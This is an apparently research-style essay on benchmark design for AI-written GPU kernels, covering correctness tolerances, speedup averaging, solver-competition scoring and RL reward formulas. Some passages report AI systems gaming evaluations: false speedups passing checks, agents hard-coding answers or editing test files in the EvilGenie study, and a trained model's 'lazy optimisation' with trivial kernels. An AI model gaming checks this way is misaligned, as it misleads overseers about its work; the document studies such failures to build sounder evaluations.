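A correct program that is falsely rejected gets no credit, and testing on more problems makes a false rejection more likely. If rounding causes a correct program to fail on 0.1% of problems, the program fails a five-problem check 0.5% of the time and a 299-problem check 26% of the time. A designer who adds problems therefore also needs a comparison that rejects fewer correct answers.

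Even a textbook program can fail a correctness check. Martínez and Sorensen gave KernelBench a plain matrix-by-vector multiplication that adds about a million products from left to right. The check rejected it because its output differed from the expected result by 53.5. With inputs between 0 and 1, the correct sums are around 262,000, so the difference is about 0.02%, twice the relative tolerance. A more careful method of addition reduced the difference to about 0.03.

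In another of their tests, five correct matrix kernels failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 because the language they were written in uses the GPU's faster, less precise multiplication mode by default. All five passed at 0.001. KernelBench-Verified uses the same mode for its PyTorch baseline. The designer should state in the task whether a candidate may use this mode, instead of allowing or ruling it out only through the choice of tolerance.

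Extreme test inputs cause false rejections too. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published random tester that draws numbers across six orders of magnitude, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. The full test set in *KernelMutate* flagged 7 of 16 known-good kernels, always on numbers close to the largest the format can hold. Five ordinary random inputs flagged none of the 16. Both the full set and the five random inputs caught all 10 deliberately broken kernels in the same collection.

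Correct code sometimes fails a check because the reference is inaccurate. With PyTorch's default tolerances, Shi's tests rejected 24% of correct runs of kernels from the Liger library, often because the 16-bit PyTorch reference was less accurate than the kernel. In one case the exact answer was 0.00146491. The kernel returned 0.00146484, while PyTorch returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench tasks whose 32-bit reference differs from a 64-bit run of the same code by more than the benchmark's tolerance. Passing or failing those tasks is meaningless for any 32-bit program, so a designer should drop them or use a 64-bit reference on milder inputs.

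The harness can also contain mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues once saw errors of 140% in three correct convolution kernels. Their harness had given the candidate and the reference different random weights because it hadn't reset the random seed before creating each one.

A test can also fail because another job has used up the GPU's memory or because a hardware fault has produced a wrong number. *KernelMutate* uses a third verdict, inconclusive, for memory shortages, timeouts and failures of the reference. An inconclusive result should earn no credit, but the harness can repeat the test on another machine. It shouldn't repeat a test only because the answer was wrong, since a program with a race condition that causes wrong answers in 10% of runs would usually pass the second time. A fairer method is to run a known-good program on the same machine and discard the result only if that program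 fails too.

### Calibrating the check

The designer can also set the tolerance with the known-good and broken programs used to try out the generator. The known-good programs should run on every kind of problem in the test and solve the task in different ways, such as by adding numbers in different orders, because a single version would make the tolerance too narrow. The designer can make broken programs by slightly changing a correct one, for example so that it skips the last row, omits a step that makes threads wait for each other, or returns zeros.

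The tolerance must be above the largest error of the known-good programs and below the errors of the broken ones. In *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) set tolerances from the errors of correct kernels. For each operation and number format, Sarkar recorded the largest error in each run, took the value that 95% of the runs stayed below, and multiplied it by 1.5. For one 16-bit kernel, this lowered the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.000023. The share of faulty runs caught rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, but 20 of 1,882 correct runs now failed.

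The recipe works only if later inputs resemble those used for calibration. When Shi applied it to kernels from three other libraries and compared them with PyTorch, it rejected 31% to 41% of later correct runs. Shi also tried 400 other ways of tuning fixed tolerances, and none worked as well as limits calculated separately for each input.

| Check | Faults caught | Correct runs or programs rejected |
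|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked tolerances (Sarkar) | 1,805 of 2,467 runs | 0 of 1,882 runs |
| Calibrated tolerances (Sarkar) | 2,034 of 2,467 runs | 20 of 1,882 runs |
| Best tuned tolerance with few false alarms (Shi) | 31 of 53 programs | at most 1% of runs |
| Tuned tolerances that catch more (Shi) | 50 of 53 programs | at least 12% of runs |
| Separate limit for each output (Shi) | 50 of 53 programs | 0 of 1,680 runs |

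If the errors of correct and broken programs overlap, no tolerance can separate them. The designer then has to change the test inputs, use a more precise reference or check some other property of the answer.

Calibration sets are usually small, so a result with no errors proves little, as the rule of three shows. The check in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* later passed all 16 correct kernels and caught all 10 faulty ones on five types of GPU. Even if those kernels were a random sample, the check could still reject up to 17% of correct kernels and miss up to 26% of faulty ones. Running the same 26 kernels on more GPUs doesn't lower those limits, because it adds no new kernels. The designer should also keep some known programs out of the tuning and measure the final error rates only on those.

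Programs known to be correct or broken are also useful after calibration. Agarwal and colleagues found ten mistakes in their own measurements, four of them by running a known-good kernel through the whole process. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* comes with 19 broken kernels that the check must reject, including one that returns its input and one that works at only one size. The verifier's developers used seven of their own kernels as the known-good set. The check flagged one of them, and the developers found that the kernel didn't test its input's dimensions.

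## Combining correctness and speed into one score

After the correctness check, the harness combines each program's verdict and running time into a score. The designer decides how to score a failed task and how much credit earned elsewhere a wrong answer cancels. These decisions can reverse the ranking of the same programs.

Suppose a benchmark has four tasks, and the reference program for each task runs in 50 ms. Submission A contains four correct programs, each with a speedup of 2×. Submission B contains three correct programs, each with a speedup of 8×, and a fourth that gives wrong answers.

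### What a failed task is worth

The strictest option gives the failed task a speedup of zero. A fallback gives it 1×, on the reasoning that a user who notices the fault will keep using the reference program. Exclusion leaves the task out of the average. Partial credit multiplies the speedup by the share of test problems the program gets right. If B's fourth program also runs at 8× and is right on 90% of the problems, its score is 7.2×.

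The score also depends on which average the designer uses. For n speedups s1 to sn, the usual choices are:

```
arithmetic mean = (s1 + s2 + ... + sn) / n
geometric mean  = (s1 × s2 × ... × sn)^(1/n)
harmonic mean   = n / (1/s1 + 1/s2 + ... + 1/sn)
```

A scores 2 on all three. B's score ranges from 0 to 8:

| Rule for B's failed task | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 0 | 0 |
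| Fallback to 1× | 6.25 | 4.76 | 2.91 |
| Exclusion | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Partial credit (90% right) | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Whole submission loses credit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit is the hardest of these to defend. A route-finder that stops at the first route it finds might run at 10× and be right on 70% of graphs. Multiplying the two would give it a score of 7×, while a correct program that searches from both ends would score 2×. In a speed benchmark, partial credit rewards skipped work, though it makes sense for large programs such as databases, where a user can benefit from the features that work. If a task can tolerate some error, the designer should state the allowed error in the task description and require every program to stay within it.

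The 1× fallback is consistent only if it covers correct programs that are slower than the reference program as well as failed tasks, since a user would keep the reference program in both cases. All seven AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested had average speedups below 1×, from 0.47× to 0.88×. If only failed tasks received 1×, a model that failed every task would have beaten all seven. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the fallback in both cases when calculating a geometric mean for its 32 tasks, which are adapted from scientific applications and supercomputing competitions.

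### Why one zero can erase an average

A geometric mean multiplies the speedups, so a single zero makes the mean zero. The harmonic mean also falls to zero as any speedup s approaches zero, because it divides by the sum of the inverses, and 1/s grows without limit. In both cases, B's three good programs have no effect on the score. Replacing the zero with a small number doesn't solve the problem, because the score then depends on which number is chosen. B's geometric mean is 1.5× if the failure counts as 0.01× and 0.48× if it counts as 0.0001×.

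If the reference programs take equally long on every task, the harmonic mean is the speedup for running all the tasks once. Here they take 50 ms per task, or 200 ms for all four. B's three correct programs take 6.25 ms each, and the reference program takes 50 ms for the fourth task, so the total is 68.75 ms and the speedup is 200/68.75 = 2.91×. Even if B's three correct programs took no time, the mean could not exceed 4×, because the fourth task would still take 50 ms.

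AlgoTune's headline score, according to Epoch AI, is the harmonic mean of the speedups on all 154 tasks. Failed tasks therefore need a positive value too, because a single zero would reduce the whole score to zero. If failed tasks counted as 1×, a system that reached 4× on 100 tasks and failed the other 54 would score 1.95×.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the share of time saved instead of the speedup. The score for a task is

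score = correct × max(0, 1 − candidate time / reference time)

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A speedup of 2× earns 0.5 and one of 8× earns 0.875, while a wrong program and a slow one both earn zero. Averaging these scores is safe because a zero here means "no time saved" and not "infinitely slow". A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.656. This is the harmonic mean with a 1× fallback on a different scale, since 1/(1 − 0.656) = 2.91.

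In the paper's own results, the leading model depended on the choice of average. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved 67.4% of the reference program's time on average and Claude Opus 5.5 saved 59.4%, but Opus had the higher geometric mean speedup, 3.94× against 3.83×. Going from 10× to 20× raises a geometric mean as much as going from 1× to 2×, although it saves only another 5% of the reference program's time. Three of the Opus runs counted as failures because the provider's safety system had stopped them. Leaving them out would have raised Opus's geometric mean to about 4.5×.

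The geometric mean still has the advantage that changing the baseline doesn't change the ranking, as *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) points out. Suppose a program is twice as fast as the reference on one task and half as fast on another. The arithmetic mean of its speedups is 1.25×, but if the program is used as the baseline instead, the reference's mean speedup is also 1.25×. The geometric mean is 1× in both cases.

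A geometric mean ignores how long each task takes. In one of Gallego's grid simulations, Claude Opus 4.7's final program ran at 0.96× on the two larger grids and still scored 1.13× overall, so it must have run at about 1.57× on the smallest. Someone who ran all three grids for the same number of steps would probably have lost time.

A harmonic mean without a 1× floor has the opposite weakness, because a few very slow programs can determine the score. Ten programs at 0.01× add 1,000 to the sum of inverses, about twice as much as 488 programs at 1×. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found a similar imbalance in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 speed improvements to real software projects. Its scoring rule also gives slow results a very large weight, and the worst ten tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of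 a submission's score. When Chen and colleagues limited the penalty for slow programs, six of the eight submissions they compared changed rank.

The averages also differ in how much a false speedup raises them if it gets past the correctness check. If a benchmark has 99 genuine results of 1× and one false result of 374×, the figure for GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, the arithmetic mean is 4.73×, the geometric mean 1.06× and the harmonic mean 1.01×. An arithmetic mean of speedups is therefore a poor choice even for a benchmark with a careful check.

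### How exclusion can reward a failure

The average speedup that Zhang and colleagues report leaves out failed tasks, so it measures how fast a model's programs are when they are correct. This is useful to someone who tests every program and throws away the failures. It is flawed as a ranking because a wrong program can raise a model's score. Suppose a model reaches 4× on three easy tasks and 1.1× on a hard one, for a geometric mean of 2.9×. If its program for the hard task had been wrong, its score would have been 4×.

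Excluding unsolved tasks also means that two models' averages cover different tasks. On KernelBench's single operations, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.53× over the 75% of tasks it solved, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.46× over the 95% it solved. Opus 4.7's average may be lower only because the extra tasks it solved were ones where PyTorch is hard to match. When Zhang and colleagues measured the share of all tasks on which each model beat PyTorch, Opus 4.7 was slightly ahead, with 35% against 34%.

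A more extreme case comes from Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfCodeBench*, a collection of 1,854 tasks in six programming languages. Each task has a slow reference program and a faster version based on expert work. The benchmark measures how much of the gap between them a candidate closes:

credit = correct × (reference time − candidate time) / (reference time − expert time)

The harness limits the fraction to between 0 and 1, so matching or beating the expert scores 1. If an expert could reach 4× on each of the four tasks in the example, A would score 0.67 on each task. B would score 1 on three tasks and 0 on the fourth, for an average of 0.75. The upper limit also restricts how much a false speedup can raise the score.

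Wrong programs score zero under the formula, but the published averages evidently leave most of them out. Kimi K2.6 was correct on only 3.94% of the tasks, so its average credit could not have exceeded 3.94% if every failure counted as zero, yet the main results list it at 62.14%. That is slightly above the 61.60% listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was correct on 69.36% of the tasks. Jing and colleagues publish the share of correct programs in the same table and warn that neither number is enough alone, but sorting the table by the efficiency column still gives a misleading order.

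### Counting tasks instead of averaging speedups

The designer can avoid averages by counting tasks, as KernelBench does. Ouyang and colleagues call their headline score fast_p, where p is the speedup a program has to exceed:

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct program and a speedup above p) / (number of all tasks)

With p = 0, this score is the share of tasks with a correct program. A failed program counts the same as a slow one, and each task counts at most once, however large the speedup. The false 374× speedup adds one percentage point to the score on a set of 100 tasks.

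The drawback is that fast_p ignores how far a program's speedup is from the threshold. In the example, fast_1 is 100% for A and 75% for B. At p = 2, B stays at 75% but A drops to 0%, because its speedups are exactly 2× and the formula requires more than 2×. Liu and colleagues count programs at least 2× faster, so A would keep its 100% under their wording. Publishing results for several thresholds shows much more than publishing them for only one.

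AI systems often get several attempts at a task, and the score then has to combine those as well. Cui, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *HPC-Bench*, generated 10 programs per task and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would be correct and fast enough. If c of N programs qualify, the chance for k programs picked at random is

Fast@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from N. If 2 of the 10 qualify and k is 3, there are 120 ways to choose three programs, and 56 of them contain no qualifying program. The chance of success is 1 − 56/120 = 53%.

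Their second measure, Speedup@k, is the expected speedup of the best of k programs. Wrong programs have a speedup of zero, and so does any task where no attempt reaches the threshold. The average over tasks is arithmetic, which works with zeros but makes the result easy to misread. For ordinary single-threaded code, Qwen3-Coder scored 0.94× with three attempts and a threshold of 1×. Its chance of success was 0.67, so its average speedup when it succeeded was about 0.94/0.67 = 1.4×. The score is below 1× because failures, including programs slower than the original, count as zero.

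### How much one wrong answer takes away

The formulas above differ in how much of a model's work loses credit when one program is wrong. When a model has several attempts, only the wrong attempt loses credit. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use the fastest correct program of five, so four wrong ones don't affect the speedup. This score suits a user who can generate and test five programs, but it doesn't show how often a single attempt fails.

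Gallego's score withdraws credit for a whole task if the program fails on any configuration. For a task with three measured configurations, the score is

score = (f1 × f2 × f3)^(1/3) × c1 × c2 × c3

Each f is the program's speed as a share of the hardware's limit, and each c is 1 if the answers for that configuration are right and 0 if they are wrong. Wrong answers on any one configuration make the whole score zero, however fast the program is. Dividing this score by the starting program's score cancels the hardware limits and leaves a geometric mean of speedups. Gallego scores the held-out configuration separately, using its own f and c. This shows whether a program failed on the configurations measured during the search or only on the held-out one.

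The largest unit is the whole submission. On the four tasks, the product of flags gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0. This rule becomes very severe with many tasks. A system with a 99% chance of being right on each of 250 tasks has only an 8% chance of getting them all right. None of the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested was correct on every task, so all would have scored zero.

The unit being scored should be whatever a user would adopt as a whole. A route-finder that fails on large maps is one program, and its speed on small maps doesn't make up for wrong routes on large ones. The programs for 250 KernelBench tasks are independent, so a wrong softmax doesn't make a correct matrix multiplication less useful. A stricter rule would be reasonable if the same programs shipped together as one library to replace PyTorch's.

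### How solver competitions treat wrong answers

Competitions for logic solvers have dealt with this problem for years. A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula can be made true. Under SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, one wrong answer or certificate disqualifies a solver from every award.

Such a strict rule is workable because organisers can verify the answers. A solver that reports that a formula can be made true must supply values that make it true. If it reports that the formula can't be made true, the main track requires a proof that a separate program can check. The rules of SAT Competition (2014) required proofs only in some tracks. In the others, a solver that wrongly reported that a formula couldn't be made true was disqualified only if another solver had shown that it could. In a benchmark for numerical programs, a verdict often depends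 on a tolerance and is less certain, so disqualification is more likely to punish a correct program.

A related competition, SMT-COMP, covers formulas that can also contain arithmetic and other theories. Its rules, set out in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* by Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), rank the solvers in each division by fewest errors, breaking ties first by number of correct answers and then by running time. In one track, each benchmark contains a series of questions, and one wrong answer cancels the credit for all the correct ones in that series.

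For the overall ranking across divisions, a solver with no errors in a division scores the square of the share of problems it solved there. A solver with any error in a division scores −2 there. The organisers then weight each division by the logarithm of its size. If the four example tasks were a division, A would score 1 and B would score −2 before weighting. If B had answered "unknown" on the fourth task, it would have scored (3/4)² ≈ 0.56.

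The organisers chose a score of −2 for an error as a compromise between reliability and innovation. Suppose a new solver can answer everything in a division but has a probability p of containing a bug that produces an error. Entering it earns 1 × (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p on average, which is positive if p is below one third. A larger penalty would keep out more of the experimental solvers.

Distinguishing a wrong answer from no answer is useful for speed benchmarks too. If a candidate program stops with an error, the user notices and can run the reference program, so a 1× fallback is a fair estimate of what the user gets, though slightly generous because the failed attempt also took time. If the candidate returns a wrong route, the user gets no warning and may act on it. Giving both failures the same 1× fallback is therefore too lenient towards the wrong route.

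SMT-COMP also has a time-based measure, PAR-2, which counts an unsolved problem as taking twice the time limit. A speed benchmark could adapt this by counting a wrong answer as taking twice the reference program's time, a speedup of 0.5×. B's harmonic mean would then be 4/(3/8 + 2) = 1.68×, below A's 2×. The factor of two is arbitrary, but it makes a wrong answer score worse than no improvement, and it keeps the harmonic mean usable, which a speedup of zero would not.

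### Timing noise near a threshold

Any rule that depends on whether a program is faster than the reference must account for noisy measurements. Liu and colleagues ran the unmodified programs for all 32 of their tasks through the final scoring. The measured speedups ranged from 0.923× to 1.017×, although the true value was always 1×. With a threshold of exactly 1×, some of these unchanged programs would have counted as improvements.

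Allowing several attempts makes this worse. If noise is equally likely to push a reading up or down, one copy of the reference program has a 50% chance of appearing faster than the original. With five copies, the chance that at least one appears faster is 1 − (1/2)^5 = 97%. The winning score is also inflated if noise shifts each speedup by about 2%, because the best of five equally fast programs will then look about 2.3% faster than it is. The harness can remove this bias by timing the chosen program again and using only the new reading.

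Some benchmarks take far too few timing measurements. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks of Python tasks that come with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. Two of them timed each program only once. Le and colleagues ran both solutions 30 times for each of 1,538 tasks, and the supposedly faster one was significantly faster in only 94 (6.11%).

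Noise explains only part of that result. In a sample of 308 of the remaining tasks, 99 of the "faster" solutions contained no meaningful improvement. One just reordered the same conditions. The other 209 contained changes that could save time, but the test inputs were too small to show it, and more timing runs wouldn't fix that.

Repeated runs help when the inputs are large enough. If single readings vary by 5%, a speedup based on one run of each program is uncertain by about 7%, so a real gain of 5% can't be distinguished from noise. With 30 runs of each, the uncertainty falls to about 1.3%. The harness can then count a program as faster only if its measured gain is at least twice that uncertainty. *SWE-Opt* (2026) describes a threshold of this kind that accounts for variation both between runs in one software container and between containers.

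A fixed margin, such as Gallego's 1.05×, is simpler. Liu and colleagues use 1.25× as one of their thresholds, well above any speedup they measured for unchanged programs. However, a margin excludes small, real gains, and timing noise still affects results near it. A program whose true speedup is exactly 1.05× will pass a 1.05× threshold about half the time. Scores that rise gradually with speed are less sensitive to noise, because a 2% timing error changes a task's score only slightly and errors on different tasks partly cancel.

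Repeating runs on one machine doesn't show whether a speedup holds on another. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) reports that its overall score varies by less than 0.5% between evaluation runs. Chen and colleagues reran its expert improvements three times on each of four types of cloud machine, and 28 of the 498 were slower than the original code at least once. Only 48 of the 140 expert improvements in SWE-Perf, a similar benchmark, were faster every time, mainly because the median change in running time was 0.03%. The number of tasks that pass a speed threshold can also change with the hardware. Ouyang and colleagues found that the kernels DeepSeek R1 wrote for chains of operations beat PyTorch on 36% of tasks on one GPU and 47% on another.

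A system's score can vary more when it writes new programs than when the same programs are timed again. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same programs, a system's average saving changed by about 1.5 percentage points. When two systems wrote new programs, their scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. Liu and colleagues therefore don't treat a difference of a few points between single runs as a reliable ranking.

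### Reporting correctness beside the score

Even a well-designed combined score can't show whether a submission lost points through slow programs or wrong ones. A submission of four correct programs that each save 25% of the time averages a 25% saving. If wrong answers count as zero saving, a submission with one program that takes almost no time and three that give wrong answers averages nearly the same. A user who needs all four jobs done would want only the first submission.

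The same thing happens in real results. GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 tasks in *Accelerate Bench* and saved 37.9% of the time on average. Kimi K3 was correct on only 28 and saved 42.5%. Kimi K3 ranks higher by time saved, but a user who can't check every answer might reasonably choose GPT-6.1 Terra. A benchmark should therefore publish the share of correct programs next to the score, calculated over all tasks, along with the number of tasks behind any average that leaves out failures.

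Splitting the failures by type also helps. Of the 660 GPU programs that Cui and colleagues generated, 39% were correct, 35% didn't compile, 5% failed while running, and 21% finished running but produced incorrect output. Without a correctness check, a developer would still notice the compilation and run-time failures, but could easily put the programs with incorrect output into use.

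## How a zero for any failure changes the search for fast programs

A scoring rule ranks finished programs, but it can also influence which programs an AI system writes. Suppose a model already has a correct route-finding program with a speedup of 2×. It considers an edit that would raise the speedup to 3×, but the edited program has only a 60% chance of passing the correctness check. If a failure scores zero, the edit is worth

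0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8×

on average, and the model does better to submit the 2× program. Partial credit reverses the decision. If the possible fault would give wrong answers on only 2% of the test problems, the faulty program still scores 0.98 × 3 = 2.94×, and the edit is worth

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2.94 = 2.98×

### What the risk of a zero encourages

Under all-or-nothing scoring, an edit that raises the speedup from a to b improves the expected score only if its chance of passing is above a/b. The 3× edit needs a chance above 67%. An edit that makes the program 10% faster needs about 91%, so a model that optimizes for the score will leave out many small improvements unless it is nearly sure they will pass.

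The model can lower the risk with fallback code. Suppose the fast method fails only on graphs with one-way roads, which make up 2% of the problems, and the program can recognise these graphs almost instantly. The program can then use the reference program's method for those graphs and the fast method for the rest. The average time per call is 0.98 × 16.7 + 0.02 × 50 = 17.3 ms, a speedup of 2.88× with every answer right. Partial credit gives no incentive to add the fallback, because the faulty version scores higher, at 2.94×.

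Testing its own work helps the model too. Suppose it can write a test that catches the fault nine times out of ten, and goes back to the 2× program whenever the test fails. The edit is then worth

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0) = 2.52×

Even a test that catches just over a quarter of such faults would make the edit worth trying. Under partial credit, a model that found the fault but couldn't repair it would submit the faulty program anyway, because 2.94× is higher than 2×.

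All this assumes that the model can accurately estimate the edit's chance of passing. A model that estimates 90% when the true chance is 60% will submit the edit untested and average 1.8×.

### Whether the search sees the verdict

The model in the example has to commit itself before it learns whether the edit passed. A search loop with the gate inside it doesn't, because the harness reports the verdict after each attempt and keeps the fastest correct program so far. If the 3× edit fails, the search still has its 2× program, so the attempt is worth

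0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6×

Risky edits can still be worth trying when any failure scores zero, provided each attempt takes little time and compute. If an edit has a 5% chance of passing, 50 independent tries give a 92% chance of at least one success. The risk then lies in faults that the correctness check can't detect.

A designer may instead apply the gate only at the end and tell the AI system about it. A language model that reads this in the task description can add fallbacks and write its own tests. A search that changes code at random can't read the description, so only the scores it receives affect it. AgentKernelArena, by Younesian and colleagues, gives each agent an isolated copy of the kernel and the task's scripts. The agent can test as much as it likes on the visible configurations, but a separate evaluator then compiles, checks and times the finished kernel and computes the final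 score.

If the AI system never learns of the final gate, the gate filters the results without steering the search. Two of the programs in Gallego's study gave wrong answers on the held-out configuration, and nothing in the search had counted against them. Such faults can be rare among the programs a search tries and common among its winners. Suppose a search tries 100 programs that pass its own tests, each with a 5% chance of a hidden fault, and the fault makes a program faster than any correct one. The fastest program is then faulty with probability

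1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

A final gate would give this search a zero almost every time, even though about 95 of its 100 programs were correct. The harness could avoid most of these zeros by checking the ten fastest programs and keeping the fastest one that passes. But if the search gets no feedback about the fault, it will keep using attempts on faulty programs, so it is usually better to test for the same kind of fault inside the loop.

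Hidden tests also don't reliably catch every kind of cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where the agents could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. The study compared hidden tests, AI judges and a check for edited test files as ways to detect this. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

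### Searching without a direction

When every failure scores zero, the score can't guide a search until it finds a correct program. A route-finder that is wrong on 1% of graphs scores the same as one that crashes immediately. Suppose a faster method needs five separate changes to the code, and a search that edits at random has a 1 in 100 chance of making each one. If each change raises the score, the search needs about 500 attempts. If the program gives wrong answers until all five changes are in place, and wrong answers score zero, the search has to make all five at once, which takes about 10 billion attempts. The zero slows a language model less, because it writes whole programs and can often make five related changes together.

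Researchers in evolutionary computation, which improves a population of solutions through repeated variation and selection, call this rule the death penalty because it removes every solution that breaks a constraint. The rule works well when valid solutions are common and close to one another. In a speed benchmark, the reference program gives the search a correct starting point, so the search can make progress as long as each faster program is a small step from the last correct one.

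The search gets stuck when it has to go through a broken program to reach a faster one. For example, a route-finder might run much faster if it stored its list of roads in a different order, but the code that writes the list and the code that reads it would both have to change. After the first change, every answer is wrong, so the program scores zero and the search discards it before the second change can repair it.

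Kalyanmoy Deb proposed a less drastic method in 2000. It compares solutions in pairs by three rules:

1. A valid solution beats an invalid one.
2. Of two valid solutions, the better one wins.
3. Of two invalid solutions, the one that breaks the constraints less wins.

Suppose program A is correct and runs at 1.2×, program B runs at 5× and is right on 99% of problems, and program C runs at 10× and is right on 40%. The death penalty keeps A and discards the others. Deb's rules rank them A, B, C, so a search that has not yet found a correct program selects B over C and moves towards correctness. Multiplying speedup by the share of right answers would rank B first with 4.95, C second with 4, and A, the only correct program, last with 1.2.

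But once the population contains plenty of correct programs, Deb's rules push the incorrect ones out, and the search can again fail to cross a gap. Thomas Runarsson and Xin Yao's stochastic ranking, also from 2000, keeps some of them. It sorts the candidates by repeatedly comparing neighbours in a list. If both are valid, it ranks them by quality. If either is invalid, it ranks them by quality with a probability of about 0.45, and otherwise by how badly they break the constraints. A fast, slightly wrong program therefore sometimes survives until a later edit repairs it. The designer can still require the final program to be correct.

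Both methods need a measure of how wrong a solution is, which is hard to find for programs. The share of failed tests can be badly misleading. The route-finder with the half-changed road list fails every test but is one edit away from being correct. The table of expected outputs in *SpecBench* passed nearly all the visible tests but was no closer to being a compiler.

STOKE, a program optimiser that Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken published in 2013, shows what a finer measure can do. It works on short, loop-free pieces of assembly code, the instructions that a processor runs directly. At each step, it changes the code at random, for example by replacing one instruction or swapping two. It then calculates

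cost = errors in the output on the test inputs + estimated running time

where the errors are mainly the number of wrong bits, with extra penalties for faults such as reading forbidden memory. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. It accepts one that raises the cost by d with probability e^(−βd), where β is a constant that sets how tolerant the search is. With β = 0.1, it accepts an increase of 10 about 37% of the time and an increase of 50 less than 1% of the time. The search can therefore pass through slightly wrong programs on its way to a faster correct one, but it seldom wanders far.

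STOKE still requires the finished code to be correct. A separate tool tries to prove that the code gives the same result as the original on every input, and if it finds an input where the results differ, that input is added to the tests used in the search. For Montgomery multiplication, a routine used in cryptography, STOKE found code about 1.6 times faster than what the GCC compiler produced at a high optimisation setting. Counting wrong bits guides the search well for a few dozen instructions, but there is less reason to expect it to work for a whole GPU program, where one misplaced index can make every number in the output wrong.

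### Three rewards used in training

In reinforcement learning, the scoring rule changes the model itself, so a habit rewarded on one task carries over to others. Three projects that trained models to write GPU kernels all gave wrong programs a reward of zero or less, but they rewarded correct ones differently.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 180 KernelBench tasks. Its reward for a program is

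reward = correct × (0.3 + speedup)

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, used a larger bonus for correctness and a limit on the credit for speed:

reward = correct × (1 + min(speedup, 3))

*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores programs in steps instead of by their speedup. A wrong program gets −1, and a correct one gets at least 1. A correct program gets 2 if it takes over 5% less time than PyTorch's ordinary mode, and 3 if it also takes over 5% less time than PyTorch's compiled mode, which is usually faster than the ordinary one.

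These formulas reward risk differently. The table shows how likely a riskier program must be to pass to be worth submitting instead of a safe one. Speedups are relative to ordinary PyTorch, and the CUDA Agent figures are based on an assumed speedup of 1.5× for compiled PyTorch. The last column uses the false speedup of 374× from GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel.

| Reward | From 1× to 2× | From 2× to 3× | From 1× to a false 374× |
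|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup alone, zero if wrong | 50% | 67% | 0.3% |
| Kevin | 57% | 70% | 0.3% |
| Dr. Kernel | 67% | 75% | 50% |
| CUDA Agent | 50% | never | 50% |

A bonus for correctness pushes the model toward safer programs, because a program that fails loses the bonus as well as the credit for speed. A limit on the credit for speed mainly affects cheating. Under Kevin's formula, a program with an apparent speedup of 374× is worth submitting even if the check would catch it 99% of the time.

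The first version of Kevin, which had one attempt at each problem, showed both of the effects expected from a flat zero. Its reward stopped rising after 50 training steps. Baronio and colleagues noticed that many kernels needed only a syntax or compilation fix to work but still got zero, which discouraged the model from writing them. The correct kernels weren't very fast, because the model used safer approaches that were more likely to produce correct code. This is the team's interpretation of one training run, which they did not compare with a run that gave credit for nearly correct answers.

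They did try giving credit to kernels that compiled or ran. The model then learned to produce kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. What worked better was to let the model revise each kernel over four turns and give every turn a share of what came later. The reward for a turn is its own score, plus 0.4 times the next turn's score, plus 0.4² = 0.16 times the one after, and so on. Suppose the first kernel is wrong, the second is correct at 0.5× and the third is correct at 2×. Their own scores are 0, 0.8 and 2.3, so the first turn earns

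0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 2.3 = 0.69

A wrong program is rewarded only if a correct one follows it, which guides the model toward correct programs without rewarding wrong answers in themselves.

With this change, the reward rose steadily. On 100 test tasks, both versions of the model found a correct kernel for 82%, but the average speedup, counting unsolved tasks as zero, was 1.10× for the version trained over several turns and 0.85× for the version trained on single attempts. In that test, each model could revise its kernels eight times, which suits a model trained to revise. When each model instead made 128 separate attempts, the version trained on single attempts was slightly ahead, at 0.70× against 0.65×.

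Dr. Kernel's training led to another kind of caution. The share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch kept growing, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimisation. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left the rest of the job to PyTorch. The new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time, so it carried little risk of error but could save almost no time. Under the formula above, such a program scores about 2 out of a possible 4 points.

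The team first suspected that unstable training caused the plateau, but stabilising the training didn't remove it. They then added a third term, the share of GPU time spent in kernels that the model wrote, and discarded most training examples in which that share was low. The proportion of faster kernels rose well above the old plateau. On KernelBench's chains of operations, 20.0% of the final 8-billion-parameter model's kernels were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, compared with 5.6% before reinforcement learning. Wrong answers earned zero throughout, so designers can counter this kind of caution without removing that rule.

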